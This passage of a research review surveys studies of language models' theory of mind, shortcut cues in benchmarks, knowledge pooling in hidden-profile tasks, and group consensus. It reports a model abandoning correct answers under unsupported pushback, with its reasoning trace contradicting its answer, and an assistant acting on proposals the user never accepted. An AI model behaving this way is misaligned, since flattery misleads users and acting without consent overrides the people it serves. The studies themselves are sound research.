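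The most useful variation changed the descriptions to contradict the real continuation and added the option "none of the above". GPT-5 chose that option 61% to 90% of the time, compared with no more than 2% with the original descriptions. So GPT-5 does respond to a speaker's mental state when that state clearly rules out the other options. Its difficulty is choosing among several fairly plausible continuations.

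Gemini 3 Pro's advantage seems to come from how it checks the options. When Mistral 24B was given Gemini's written reasoning, with references to the option letters hidden, its score on counselling rose from 6% to 60%. GPT-5's reasoning raised it only to 7%. Some of the gain may come from conclusions left in Gemini's text, which still included the steps that eliminated wrong options.

The lay participants' score is hard to believe. Yadav and colleagues report choosing workers who scored at least 80% on a replica of the inference task, yet these workers then did little better than chance. When they were wrong, they nearly always agreed on the same wrong option. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to well-made alternatives, but a comparison that puts most models 60 points above people needs a better human baseline.

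### Cheap cues in theory-of-mind tests

A model can also do well on a test without using the ability the test is meant to measure. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, checked eight theory-of-mind datasets for such shortcuts. They showed a language model some questions with their answers and had it suggest rules for answering such questions without reasoning about minds. They turned each rule into a program and ran it on other questions. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. They also measured how well features such as an option's length predicted the right answer.

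Four of the eight datasets had serious shortcuts:

| Dataset | Rules that avoid reasoning about minds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Say where the object was when the first person named in the question left | 95% |
| ExploreToM | For a room, name the only or most prominent one; for a container, name the last one mentioned | 87% |
| FANToM | Say that a person knows something if the short context names them; avoid any option that contains "does not provide" | 86% where the rules apply |
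| ToMi | For "really" or "now", name the last container; for "beginning", name the first | 75% |

Hi-ToM includes questions about what one person thinks another thinks a third thinks. The rule ignores everyone except the first person, yet it was right on 99% of the questions with the most layers. The ToMi result is less damning, because a model that names the last container when asked where the apple really is has answered correctly. But it does mean that a high overall score on ToMi can come mostly from questions that aren't about beliefs.

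Zhong and colleagues then trained two versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on ExploreToM. The larger model's score rose from 62% to about 96% on that dataset but fell from 44% to 34% on Hi-ToM. Reinforcement learning and ordinary training on the right answers had almost the same effect. This fits the sceptics' account of how models learn shortcuts in training, though Hi-ToM is an awkward choice of test because it has its own shortcut, and a model that has learned to name the last container will often give answers that don't follow it.

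On the four datasets that passed the audit, the training method mattered more. With ordinary training, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 83% on OpenToM, a set of questions about short stories. With reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers after written reasoning, the model reached 89%. The researchers then had GPT-5 make small changes to the stories that changed the right answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". Accuracy fell to 66% for the model with ordinary training and to 81% for the one trained with reinforcement learning.

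From these averages one can work out the least possible overlap between the two sets of correct answers. If $a$ is the accuracy on the original stories and $b$ the accuracy on the changed ones, then the share of originally correct answers that remain correct after the change is at least

$$\frac{a + b - 1}{a}$$

For ordinary training, this lower bound is $(0.831 + 0.660 - 1)/0.831 \approx 0.59$. For reinforcement learning, it is 0.79. So when edits reversed the right answer, the reinforcement-learning model still answered correctly on at least about 79% of the questions it had originally got right. A model relying on fixed cues couldn't do this. Some of the reinforcement-learning model's remaining errors came from edits that left the right answer unclear.

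Reinforcement learning on OpenToM also improved accuracy slightly on new material. On ToMATO, a set of conversations that had also passed the audit, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 70.4%, whereas ordinary training lowered it to 56.8%.

### Familiar tests and new ones

Even a test without superficial cues loses its value once models have trained on it. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that a GPT-3 model passed a standard test about a bag with a misleading label but failed when the bag was transparent, so anyone could see inside. Because those altered stories are now public, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new ones on the same principles for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They found that models trained to reason before answering, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude, handled the alterations more consistently than other models. They think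 such training makes models more reliable at finding the right solution rather than giving them a new way of reasoning about minds.

Reasoning models from 2025 still struggled with harder questions. In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) had experts write 800 questions that models couldn't answer by matching words in the question and the options. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on these questions and human experts scored nearly 90%. On an existing test, o3 scored 88%. That test has different questions and no human score, so o3's lower score on the new questions reflects both the loss of easy cues and any other difference in difficulty.

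*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which the words stay the same but the players' knowledge changes. Two copies of a model each play someone with a profession and try to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. For example, a chef and a surgeon might see "recipe", "scalpel", "knife" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, "knife" is the natural choice. If only the chef knows both professions, the chef should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of cooking. If neither knows the other's profession, "time" is the safest choice.

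Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, made the expected choice in nearly every game when one or both players knew the other's profession. When only one player knew the other's profession, most of the 13 other models, which included the new Gemma 4 family, made the expected choice in only 20% to 30% of games. Two players choosing at random would agree on the expected word about 6% of the time. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless it was prompted to consider what its partner knew. A common mistake was to misjudge common ground by treating private knowledge as shared.

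Such a game is much harder to pass from memory than a familiar story. But the game used only ten word lists. Gemini 3.1 Pro generated them, so that model may have benefited from its own associations.

### When people change their answers

Wording affects people's reasoning too. Far more people solve the card task when the rule is about what people may do than when it is about letters and numbers. Those who fail with letters and numbers can still reason about counterexamples in some other settings. The same may be true of a model that answers correctly in one wording and fails in another, so a single failure doesn't show that it has learned only a surface pattern.

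Stable answers can also be a fault if a change in wording alters the meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared how people and models rated scenarios before and after such changes. People's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4's by 0.42. Llama-3.1's moved by 1.18 points, but not on the same scenarios as people's. A test that measured only stability would have scored GPT-4 above the human raters.

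## Whether models pool what they know with a partner

In the card task, everyone sees the same four cards, so Ruth could have found the answer on her own. People also reason together because each of them knows something the others don't. Psychologists call a group task a hidden profile if the facts all members share point to a wrong answer, and members can find the right one only by combining facts they hold separately. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced such tasks in 1985.

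A model could follow every inference in a finished transcript and still do badly at pooling knowledge, because the group can't use a fact that nobody mentions.

### The evacuation task

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduced HiddenBench, a collection of 65 hidden profiles for language models. In one of them, four village leaders must choose between evacuating to West City, East Town and North Hill.

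All four leaders know the same seven facts. Three describe the routes: a bridge to West City, a tunnel to East Town, and a driveway and walking trails to North Hill. The other four are that West City's hotels have supplies, East Town offers shelter and volunteers, North Hill's school is usable but lacks privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Based on these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice. But each leader also knows one fact that the others don't.

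| Destination | What two leaders know separately | What follows from both facts |
|---|---|---|
| West City | The river is just below the bridge; a dam upstream is about to release water | The bridge will probably flood |
| East Town | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel; a massive fire has blocked the truck | The tunnel route is blocked |
| North Hill | Nothing | The driveway is still open, so this is the right choice |

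None of the four private facts determines the answer by itself. The leader who knows about the truck has no reason to think it important until someone mentions the fire. The leaders also don't know that their information differs. To solve the task, they have to consider that others may know something relevant, and then either ask about it or mention facts that seem minor.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. After discussion, the agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts from the start. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67% after discussion, while GPT-5 Nano didn't improve at all. How well a model reasoned on its own was a poor predictor of how well it did in a group. Versions of GPT-5 did very well with all the facts, but in groups they did little better than smaller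 models such as GPT-4.1 Mini.

To find out where the discussions failed, the researchers changed the procedure on 18 of the tasks. When every agent's first message listed everything it knew, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When an extra agent instead summarized the discussion after each round, accuracy reached only 24.1% and 71.3%. So the models could use the facts once someone had stated them. They failed mainly because they neither volunteered what they knew nor asked what others might know. In the better discussions, agents made remarks such as "Your point about the dam is new to me", while in the worse ones they quickly agreed on East Town.

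### People on the same tasks

Li and colleagues also gave the evacuation task and two others to 96 people, who chatted in groups of four for 15 minutes. Each person earned a dollar for the right answer and another if the whole group chose it. The ceiling in the table is the accuracy of people or agents who had all the facts from the start.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
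| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Since the starting points and ceilings differ, a fairer comparison is the share of the possible gain that each achieved:

$$\frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{before}}$$

This is $0.260/0.479$, or about 54%, for people and $0.225/0.725$, or about 31%, for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 reasoned better than people when it had all the facts but gained less from talking.

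Part of the difference may come from the members' initial preferences. If each of four people independently has a 12.5% chance of starting with the right answer, about 41% of groups have at least one member who favours it. For GPT-4.1, the figure is about 3%. A member who already prefers North Hill gives the others a reason to explain why they don't, which may bring out private facts. Four copies of the same model, with nearly the same information, have little to disagree about. The prompt also limited each message to one or two sentences, although 15 rounds left ample room for each model to mention one private fact.

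Models in general aren't necessarily worse than people at pooling what they know. Over all 65 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved about 59% of its possible gain. That isn't directly comparable with the human figure, because people did only three of the tasks. Also, GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved with all the facts and usually failed without them.

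### When failure is the human pattern

People are known to struggle with hidden profiles. According to *Consilience* (2026), a 2012 meta-analysis found that groups discussed much more of the information their members had in common than of the information only one member had. Groups with hidden profiles were also much less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information.

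In a new experiment, people shared little of what only they knew. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Each candidate had ten ratings. All members saw four of them, and each member alone saw another two. Only 32.6% of groups working without help agreed on the best candidate. On average, these groups mentioned 1.7 of the six private ratings for that candidate.

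This makes it hard to judge from hidden profiles what a model has learned from human dialogue. A model that predicts such discussions well should generate discussions in which people dwell on what everyone knows and settle too early. If it continued the evacuation discussion as people would, the leaders would often choose the wrong town. A low score can therefore mean that a model predicts people well but participates badly. The same ambiguity arises when models replay discussions of the card task and reach consensus too soon.

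The pattern of errors is more informative than the score. A model that faithfully imitated the people in the study by Li and colleagues would start with the right answer about 12% of the time and choose it about 60% of the time when given all the facts. GPT-4.1 did neither, so it wasn't simply reproducing human performance. But GPT-4.1 is an assistant, and the prompt asked it to reason carefully, not to act like a typical participant. For a better test, researchers could give a base model the first half of real discussions and compare the probability it assigns to someone mentioning a private fact with how often people do so. None of the studies here does this.

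A model can also help people avoid mistakes that groups of models make. In other groups in the study by Córdova and colleagues, GPT-5 followed the chat and sometimes summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members to contribute, or argued for another candidate when the group seemed to agree too quickly. It had no access to the ratings that identified the best candidate. The share of groups that chose correctly rose to 56.5%, whether GPT-5 wrote to the whole group or privately to each member.

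Groups that shared a facilitator mentioned 2.3 private ratings of the best candidate, so they still left out most of this information. The researchers also chose the three kinds of intervention from earlier research on groups and described in the prompt when each would be useful. The result shows that GPT-5 can recognize when a discussion needs help if someone tells it what to look for, but not that it would do so when it is an ordinary member of the group.

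### Getting models to share

Instructions make a large difference to groups of models too. Li and colleagues tried a protocol that didn't tell the agents their information differed. In each of two rounds, every agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. On the 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1, from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 4.3% to 74.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

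The size of these gains is uncertain because the starting figures are strangely low. Without the protocol, GPT-4.1 averaged about 34% over all 65 tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 55%. Still, the protocol's results are well above those averages too.

Simpler changes helped less. On the three tasks that people had done, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 36.7% when agents were told that members had different information, and to 46.7% when they were told to share everything. Longer discussions brought no clear benefit. Telling one of the four agents to disagree raised accuracy to 49.2%, but the same change lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%.

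Agents may also be able to solve these tasks by a shortcut. In every hidden profile, the option that looks best at first is wrong, so telling agents to look for reasons against the leading option pushes them towards the right answer whatever the evidence. Similarly, private facts in these tasks are nearly always the useful ones, so agents can favour unusual facts instead of weighing them.

Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, tested how much this matters. They had agents state their facts, condensed the discussion into short notes, and asked a model to decide from the notes alone. On HiddenBench, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right answer 88% of the time when the notes gave priority to the facts stated by the fewest agents. The researchers then built 480 new tasks in which helpful, misleading and irrelevant facts could each be shared or private. On these, accuracy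 was 64.0% with the same rule and 64.5% with facts picked at random. Success on ordinary hidden profiles is therefore weak evidence that a group has weighed its facts well, unless researchers also include tasks where the private facts mislead.

Imel and colleagues found another error in how models weigh evidence. Each line in the notes named the agents who held that fact, and the models gave more weight to facts with several names. The extra names added no evidence, because the researchers had given the same fact to several agents. Such weighting could be sensible in a real investigation, where four people who independently saw a flooded bridge are better evidence than one. In tasks with the usual hidden-profile setup, removing the names raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points.

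When the agents held their own discussions instead of reciting their facts, a model that read the full transcript did worse than one with no notes. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the crucial facts often go unsaid. What the agents did say mostly favoured the wrong option.

### What a message has to contain

If all four village leaders say only which town they prefer, they may all say East Town, and nobody learns about the truck, the fire, the river or the dam. More precise statements of opinion may not help either. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If each type is equally likely in both cases, either agent alone should say that there is a 50% chance of a match. They learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but they can work out whether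 the connectors match by telling each other the types.

Chu and Shen measure what such reports leave out. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $P$ the reported probabilities and $U$ the underlying facts. Leaving aside any information that all the agents share, the loss is

$$\Delta = H(Y \mid P) - H(Y \mid U)$$

Here $H$ is the lowest average loss any predictor could achieve with that information, in the same units as a language model's training loss. In the connector example, $H$ is $\ln 2$ with the reports and 0 with the facts, so the reports lose $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which no listener can recover, however skilled.

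In a more detailed version, where temperature and capacity also had to match, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60. A model that read the facts directly got all 60 right. In nine settings of another task, the loss for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model was within 0.020 of what the theory predicted. These were artificial tasks with small open models, but the limit applies to any reasoner, including people.

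In other cases a probability carries much more than an opinion. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, analyse a task with three clues $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Alice sees the first and third clues and Bob sees the second. The probability that the answer is yes is

$$0.5 + 0.20\,b_1 + 0.15\,b_1b_2 + 0.10\,b_1b_2b_3$$

Suppose the clues are +1, −1 and +1, so the true probability is 0.45 and the best answer is no. If Alice and Bob exchange only answers, they proceed as follows:

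1. Alice doesn't know Bob's clue, so the last two terms average out to zero. Her estimate is 0.70, and she says yes.
2. Bob infers that $b_1$ is +1. His estimate is 0.55, and he also says yes.
3. Bob's estimate would have been 0.85 if his clue had been +1, so he would have said yes in either case. Alice learns nothing from his agreement and stays with yes.

If they exchange probabilities, Alice says 0.70 and Bob says 0.55. Alice can then work out that Bob's clue is −1, add her own third clue, and arrive at 0.45. If they exchange only answers, their final choice differs from the best one in a quarter of all cases.

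This works because each possible clue leads Bob to a different number, so his number reveals the clue. In the connector example, every clue leads to the same number, so it doesn't reveal which clue he has. Real models also have to state their probabilities accurately. Shi and colleagues had language models work through a maze in which each saw only part of the map. The models' stated probabilities were often no more useful than their proposed moves, but became more useful after the researchers corrected them for systematic errors.

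People usually give reasons instead of numbers, and a partner can learn the fact itself from a reason such as "there's a fire on the road". But the partner may learn almost nothing from "agreed" if the speaker would have said it anyway.

Asking a question is another way to get the right fact into a message. In one of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent had an error code and another had a manual of 16 or 64 entries, too long to send in full within the message length limit. When the first agent sent the code before the second replied, two Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly. When the second agent had to send entries without knowing the code, they answered 74 correctly. The advantage disappeared when a compact format let the whole manual fit. When a small Gemma model had the chance to ask, it left the code out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges.

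Here, though, the agent with the code knew exactly what it was missing, whereas nobody in the evacuation task knows there is a truck to ask about.

### Planning together, and newer models

*LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests tasks in which the gaps in each agent's knowledge are easier to see. In one task, two agents plan a menu for guests, and each has only part of the information about ingredients and preferences. In another, a leader and two workers divide up jobs, and each knows only its own resources and some of the shared ones. The software has each agent estimate the whole situation so that the agent can notice what it doesn't know.

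The table gives scores for agents that had to talk and for a single agent that had all their information. Each score is a percentage of the best possible result, and a plan that breaks a constraint scores zero.

| Model | Menu, numerical information: talking / one informed agent | Menu, partly in words: talking / one informed agent | Dividing jobs: talking / one informed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
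| GPT-5.1 | 95.6 / 96.7 | 56.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 91.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.4 / 97.4 | 78.5 / 92.5 | 53.5 / 79.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.6 / 95.7 | 65.0 / 75.6 | 60.1 / 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.1 / 94.6 | 28.2 / 84.6 | 49.7 / 40.5 |

When GPT-5.1 agents had to talk to pool numerical information, they did almost as well as one fully informed agent. They did much worse when they received partial, overlapping descriptions of what the guests liked, and only 60% of their decisions were valid. In a couple of cases, the group did better than the single agent. GPT-4.1-mini was better at dividing jobs as a group because more of its plans were valid, and the researchers suggest that discussion let the agents notice and correct errors. The researchers had switched off the models' internal reasoning, so these aren't the best results the models could achieve.

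None of the studies here includes the strongest models available in late 2026. The closest is GPT-5.5, tested in *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which adapts four classic experiments on human collaboration. In its standard hidden profile, all the GPT-5.5 agents chose correctly and all the Claude 4.6 Sonnet agents chose wrongly. But every reported accuracy is a multiple of one third, so each may come from a single group of three agents. When Chen and colleagues limited how much the agents could write and told them to use theories of collaboration, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. Agents with such instructions sometimes became more polite and agreed earlier instead of drawing out what the others knew. These results show that newer models can solve a hidden profile, but there are too few results to show how reliably.

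A group can also reach the right answer while accepting false claims. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents different parts of a medical case or a disaster report and mixed in misleading information. On average, seven GPT, Gemini and Qwen models answered the immediate question correctly 64.7% of the time. They scored 43.1% for keeping true facts and rejecting false ones in their shared record, and identified the unreliable agent 14.3% of the time.

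In one medical setting, GPT-5 answered 86.2% of questions correctly but scored only 33.2% on the shared record. The facts everyone had at the start were enough to answer the questions, so the agents had little need to examine the rest. But when the researchers used records that still contained errors to write broader treatment plans, 43% of the plans conflicted with those based on the correct facts. A group's final answer alone is therefore a poor measure of whether it has kept track of what it should accept.

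### Agreeing on what to call things

Human groups often fail hidden-profile tasks, but pairs of people are very good at building a private vocabulary. In a reference game, a director describes objects so that a matcher can pick them out. When the same objects come up again, people reuse and shorten the descriptions that worked, so a label can come to mean something to the pair that it wouldn't mean to anyone else.

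*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models, which process both images and text, do the same. In each of four rounds, the director described 12 baskets in a given order to a matcher who saw those baskets and four others. A person or GPT-5.2 could play either role, and the partners could write as many messages as they liked.

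Pairs of people began at about 80% accuracy and finished above 90%, while using fewer words each round. One pair came to call a basket the "scary rodent", a label the matcher had partly supplied. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents began at 92% accuracy but fell to 77%. They used about three times as many words as people in the first round, and their descriptions stayed long. Matchers often repeated the whole description to confirm it, where people would write "got it".

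Mixed pairs did worse. With GPT-5.2 as director and a person as matcher, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points per round. The model kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked. With the roles reversed, accuracy started lower than in any other pairing and didn't improve, though both partners wrote a great deal.

Imitating people can't explain this failure, though it might explain a poor score on a hidden profile. A model that had learned how such conversations usually go should predict that the labels will get shorter.

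The decline in accuracy is harder to interpret. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which lowers the score even if both partners understand the labels. It also ran without extra reasoning, to keep its replies quick. In follow-up tests with one or two pairs per setting, GPT-5.2 pairs with low or medium reasoning ended at 92%, and those with high reasoning at 100%. Zeng and colleagues see no evidence of growing common ground in these pairs because their accuracy didn't steadily improve, but it started at 92% or 100% and had little room to rise. The pairs' long, repetitive descriptions are better evidence that they weren't using their shared history efficiently.

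Pairs of different models also struggled. GPT-5.2 directing Gemini 3 Pro fell from 92% to 50%, again with very few pairs. Results from other reference games are mixed. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Jones and colleagues in which pairs of people and pairs of models both improved over 50 rounds, while pairs of one person and one model did poorly. In that study, partners couldn't discuss a description before the matcher chose. Two copies of a model may succeed partly because they describe and interpret objects the same way from the start and don't have to adapt to each other.

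Seeing what a partner is doing can make up for some of these weaknesses. *CollabSim* includes a task in which one agent guides another along a route on a map. With GPT-5.5 as the guide, accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.98 (1 is a perfect route) when the guide could see the route its partner was drawing.

A shared label is a way of speaking that both partners have accepted, and who has accepted it matters even more when they share a plan. In one example from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an assistant suggests declining future sales pitches without asking the user. In one version the user accepts, and in another the user moves on without answering. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version but ask the user in the second.

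Four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.8-Flash, got both versions right in only 3% to 14% of cases, even with the full conversation available. With one memory system, Qwen acted without permission on 26% of the ignored proposals, so many of its failures must have been of another kind, such as asking again about a plan the user had accepted. When its notes contained only the assistant's proposals, Qwen carried out 53% of the ignored ones. It was better at telling the two versions apart when the notes also said whether the user had accepted each proposal.

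### From theory-of-mind tests to conversations

All these tasks involve working out what a partner knows or wants, so training that improves theory of mind might make models better partners. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. They prompted the models either to think ahead about what might happen or to take the other person's perspective. They also trained both models on theory-of-mind questions and trained Llama with reinforcement learning. These methods had raised the models' scores on existing theory-of-mind tests.

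In simulated conversations about mathematics, physics, moral questions, code and documents, none of the methods produced a statistically significant improvement. On the academic questions, the largest overall gain was 0.25 percentage points and the largest loss was 1.76. The methods helped somewhat more in conversations about mental health and emotional support. In one set of these conversations, the prompt to think ahead raised GPT-4o's average rating from 7.37 to 7.58. Both kinds of training lowered Llama's ratings for ethical conduct.

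The researchers then had 100 people discuss a personal problem with several versions of one of the models. In each of three rounds, participants ranked the replies without knowing which version had produced them. Versions with the added methods tended to rank slightly higher than the original, but the differences could be due to chance ($p = 0.52$ for GPT-4o and $p = 0.94$ for Llama).

Several things could explain why the gains didn't carry over. The training on questions used the ExploreToM approach, so the models may have learned shortcuts like those that Zhong and colleagues found in that dataset. Some of the conversations may also have required little theory of mind, since a model that can't solve a physics problem won't solve it by understanding the user better. Both models are old, and people took part only in the conversations about personal problems. The study is therefore good evidence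 that a higher test score doesn't guarantee a better partner, but it provides little evidence about whether a model with much stronger theory of mind would be one.

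## Whether models change their minds for reasons or for agreement

Ruth may drop the 4 because the counterexample convinces her or because she gives in to the others. Researchers can tell these apart by varying what a speaker's partners say, and they have done this with language models, in one case on the card task.

### How people change their answers

*DeliData* contains 500 online group discussions of the card task, with about 14,000 messages. Each participant chose cards alone, discussed them with the group in a text chat, and then chose again. The share of correct answers rose from 11% before the discussion to 33% afterwards.

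In 35% of the discussions where exactly one person had started with the right answer, that person won over at least one other. Groups talked someone out of the right answer in only 4% of discussions, although most groups had nobody who was right to begin with. Of the groups where at least one person ended with the right answer, 43.8% had started with nobody right. These groups spent more of their messages on reasoning than groups where someone had been right from the start (43.8% against 37.8%), and fewer on proposing answers (30.4% against 35.7%). So reasons seem to have mattered, though the differences are small.

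Annotators labelled 2,048 messages as agreement and 111 as disagreement, though they counted an objection that gave a reason, like Ines's, as reasoning rather than disagreement. A model trained on such transcripts would still see far more plain agreement than plain disagreement.

In *What makes you change your mind?*, Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos (2022) tried to predict which messages would change someone's answer. They treated the last message from another person before each change as the cause of that change. In one discussion, a participant starts with the cards A and 6, adds the 7 when someone mentions that a vowel could be behind it, and drops the 6 when someone explains that nothing behind an even number matters.

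Marking every message as a cause scored 0.07, where 1 would be perfect. A method that used only the stage of the discussion and a rough running estimate of the group's performance scored 0.21. Adding a language model that read the last two messages raised the score to 0.25. So a predictor can get much of this accuracy without following the argument, as sceptics would expect. But the language model was small by current standards, and the last message before a change isn't always what caused it.

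### Replaying the discussions with models

Tengfei Shao replayed 100 of these discussions, with one model agent per participant, for *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*. Each agent started with the answer its participant had given alone. Without this step, the model would have solved the puzzle far more often than people do, and any improvement would have been weak evidence about the discussion.

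The agents were copies of DeepSeek's V4 Flash model. They saw the cards, the rule, their assigned answer and the messages in the chat, but not the solution or anyone else's starting answer. On each turn an agent could write a message or pass. In the main version, the prompt told agents to defend their assigned answer and reminded them of it every turn. Shao ran the model in a chat mode and in a reasoning mode, and measured how often groups reached full consensus, meaning all members ended with the same cards, right or wrong.

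The human rate depends heavily on how one counts:

| Human answers counted | Groups in full consensus |
|---|---|
| Last recorded selection of every member | 24.0% |
| Answers that members actually submitted (98 groups) | 52.0% |
| Only members who posted at least one message | 57.0% |
| Only groups in which everyone posted (45 groups) | 51.1% |

The 24% figure is misleading because about a fifth of participants never posted, and the software kept their last recorded selection. If Ruth and Tom settled on A and 7 while Ines was away from her keyboard, her old choice of A and 4 would count as disagreement. The agents, by contrast, almost always spoke, and the program made each give a final answer.

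The fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which everyone spoke. Of these human groups, 51.1% reached full consensus, compared with 85.2% of their replays in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, so it should be treated with caution. But comparing the agents with the answers people submitted gives almost the same gaps, 34 and 44 percentage points. The results also changed little when every replay ran to its full length instead of stopping once the agents agreed.

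The agents therefore didn't reproduce how such discussions usually end. A model that had learned only the typical outcome should reach consensus about half the time.

### Agreement on the wrong cards

The agents could have agreed because they recognized the puzzle and knew its solution. Shao tested this by replacing the puzzle's letters and numbers with the words "maple", "birch", "lantern" and "candle" and keeping the logic the same. The table covers all 100 groups.

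| Version | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat mode, original cards | 54.0% | 32.0% |
| Chat mode, renamed cards | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Reasoning mode, original cards | 84.0% | 12.0% |
| Reasoning mode, renamed cards | 24.7% | 74.0% |

With the renamed cards, reasoning-mode groups still reached consensus 98.7% of the time, but 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. So their agreement didn't depend on finding the right answer.

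It is less clear why the model groups got the answer wrong. They may have relied on their memory of the original puzzle, but the new rule is also less natural, and the words have their own associations, since maple and birch, for example, are both trees. No people tried this version. Human groups also often agree on wrong answers. By the strictest count, 11% of them agreed on the right cards and 13% on wrong ones. The model groups differed in how rarely they remained divided.

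### Hiding the other agents' messages

To measure how much the discussion contributed, Shao hid the other agents' messages, so each agent reconsidered the original cards alone. In chat mode, the rate of full consensus was 31.0% with the messages hidden and 87.0% with them visible. In reasoning mode, the rates were 91.0% and 100.0%, respectively.

So most of the agreement in reasoning mode didn't come from discussion. All the groups that agreed without seeing messages had the right answer, presumably because each agent solved the puzzle or remembered the solution. When the agents could see one another's messages, 11.7% of groups agreed on a wrong answer.

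In chat mode, the discussion had a much larger effect. It raised agreement on the right answer by 28.7 points, from 26.3% to 55.0%, and agreement on wrong answers by 27.3 points, from 4.7% to 32.0%. If agents had changed their minds only for good reasons, the discussion should have produced little agreement on wrong answers. But most agents started with wrong answers, so they received more arguments for wrong answers than for the right one. They may have followed the group, or considered its arguments and judged them badly.

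The direction of the changes is some evidence against simple conformity. In reasoning mode, 85.6% of changes moved an agent towards the right cards and 37.5% towards the current majority. In chat mode, the figures were 54.8% and 40.5%. A change can count in both categories, but following the majority can't explain most changes in reasoning mode.

### Beliefs assigned by a prompt

Ruth believes that the 4 needs turning, but the agent that replaces her has only been instructed to defend that answer. Only 34.6% of chat agents and 17.1% of reasoning agents kept their assigned answer throughout. An agent that drops its assigned answer may be returning to the one the model would have given anyway, rather than yielding to another participant. Agents could not have been yielding to others when the other messages were hidden.

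Telling agents to defend their answers lowered the share of groups that reached consensus from 98.7% to 81.7% for chat groups and from 100% to 96.0% for reasoning groups. Reminding agents of their answers every turn did not lower these rates further.

The evidence also comes mainly from one model. When Shao ran the same replay with Qwen3-14B, 65.7% of its groups reached consensus. That is far above the misleading human figure of 24%, but only about 14 points above the 52% of human groups whose submitted answers matched. By contrast, in a classroom discussion about using AI in hiring, with 20 students in five groups, agents held their assigned opinions more firmly than the students did. The sample is too small to establish much, but the result is a reason not to assume that models always agree too readily.

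The results fit the sceptics' view that models learn to produce agreement without tracking the reasons for it. But the support is weak, because DeepSeek's model had further training after next-token prediction and the agents never held their starting beliefs the way people do. A better test starts with an answer the model reached itself.

### Pushback without new evidence

In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked a model a question and then challenged its own answer eight times without giving new evidence. The challenges included "Are you sure?", appeals to experts or to what most people think, and suggestions of a wrong answer. The model's earlier replies stayed in the conversation.

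The researchers compared the model's final answer in each round with the conclusion of its reasoning trace, the text it writes before answering. In one case, Qwen3-32B correctly chose option C on a question about the tonsils. After a single "Are you sure?", it worked through the question again, concluded that the answer was C, and then answered D.

The next table shows how often Qwen3-32B gave up an answer that was right at first, and how often its trace still supported the right answer when it first did so.

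| Questions | Reasoning | Gave up a right answer | Trace still right at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | On | 12.0% | 50.7% |
| General knowledge | Off | 30.1% | 12.8% |
| Harder questions from 14 subjects | On | 17.5% | 50.0% |
| Harder questions from 14 subjects | Off | 37.1% | 14.6% |
| School mathematics | On | 4.3% | 32.0% |

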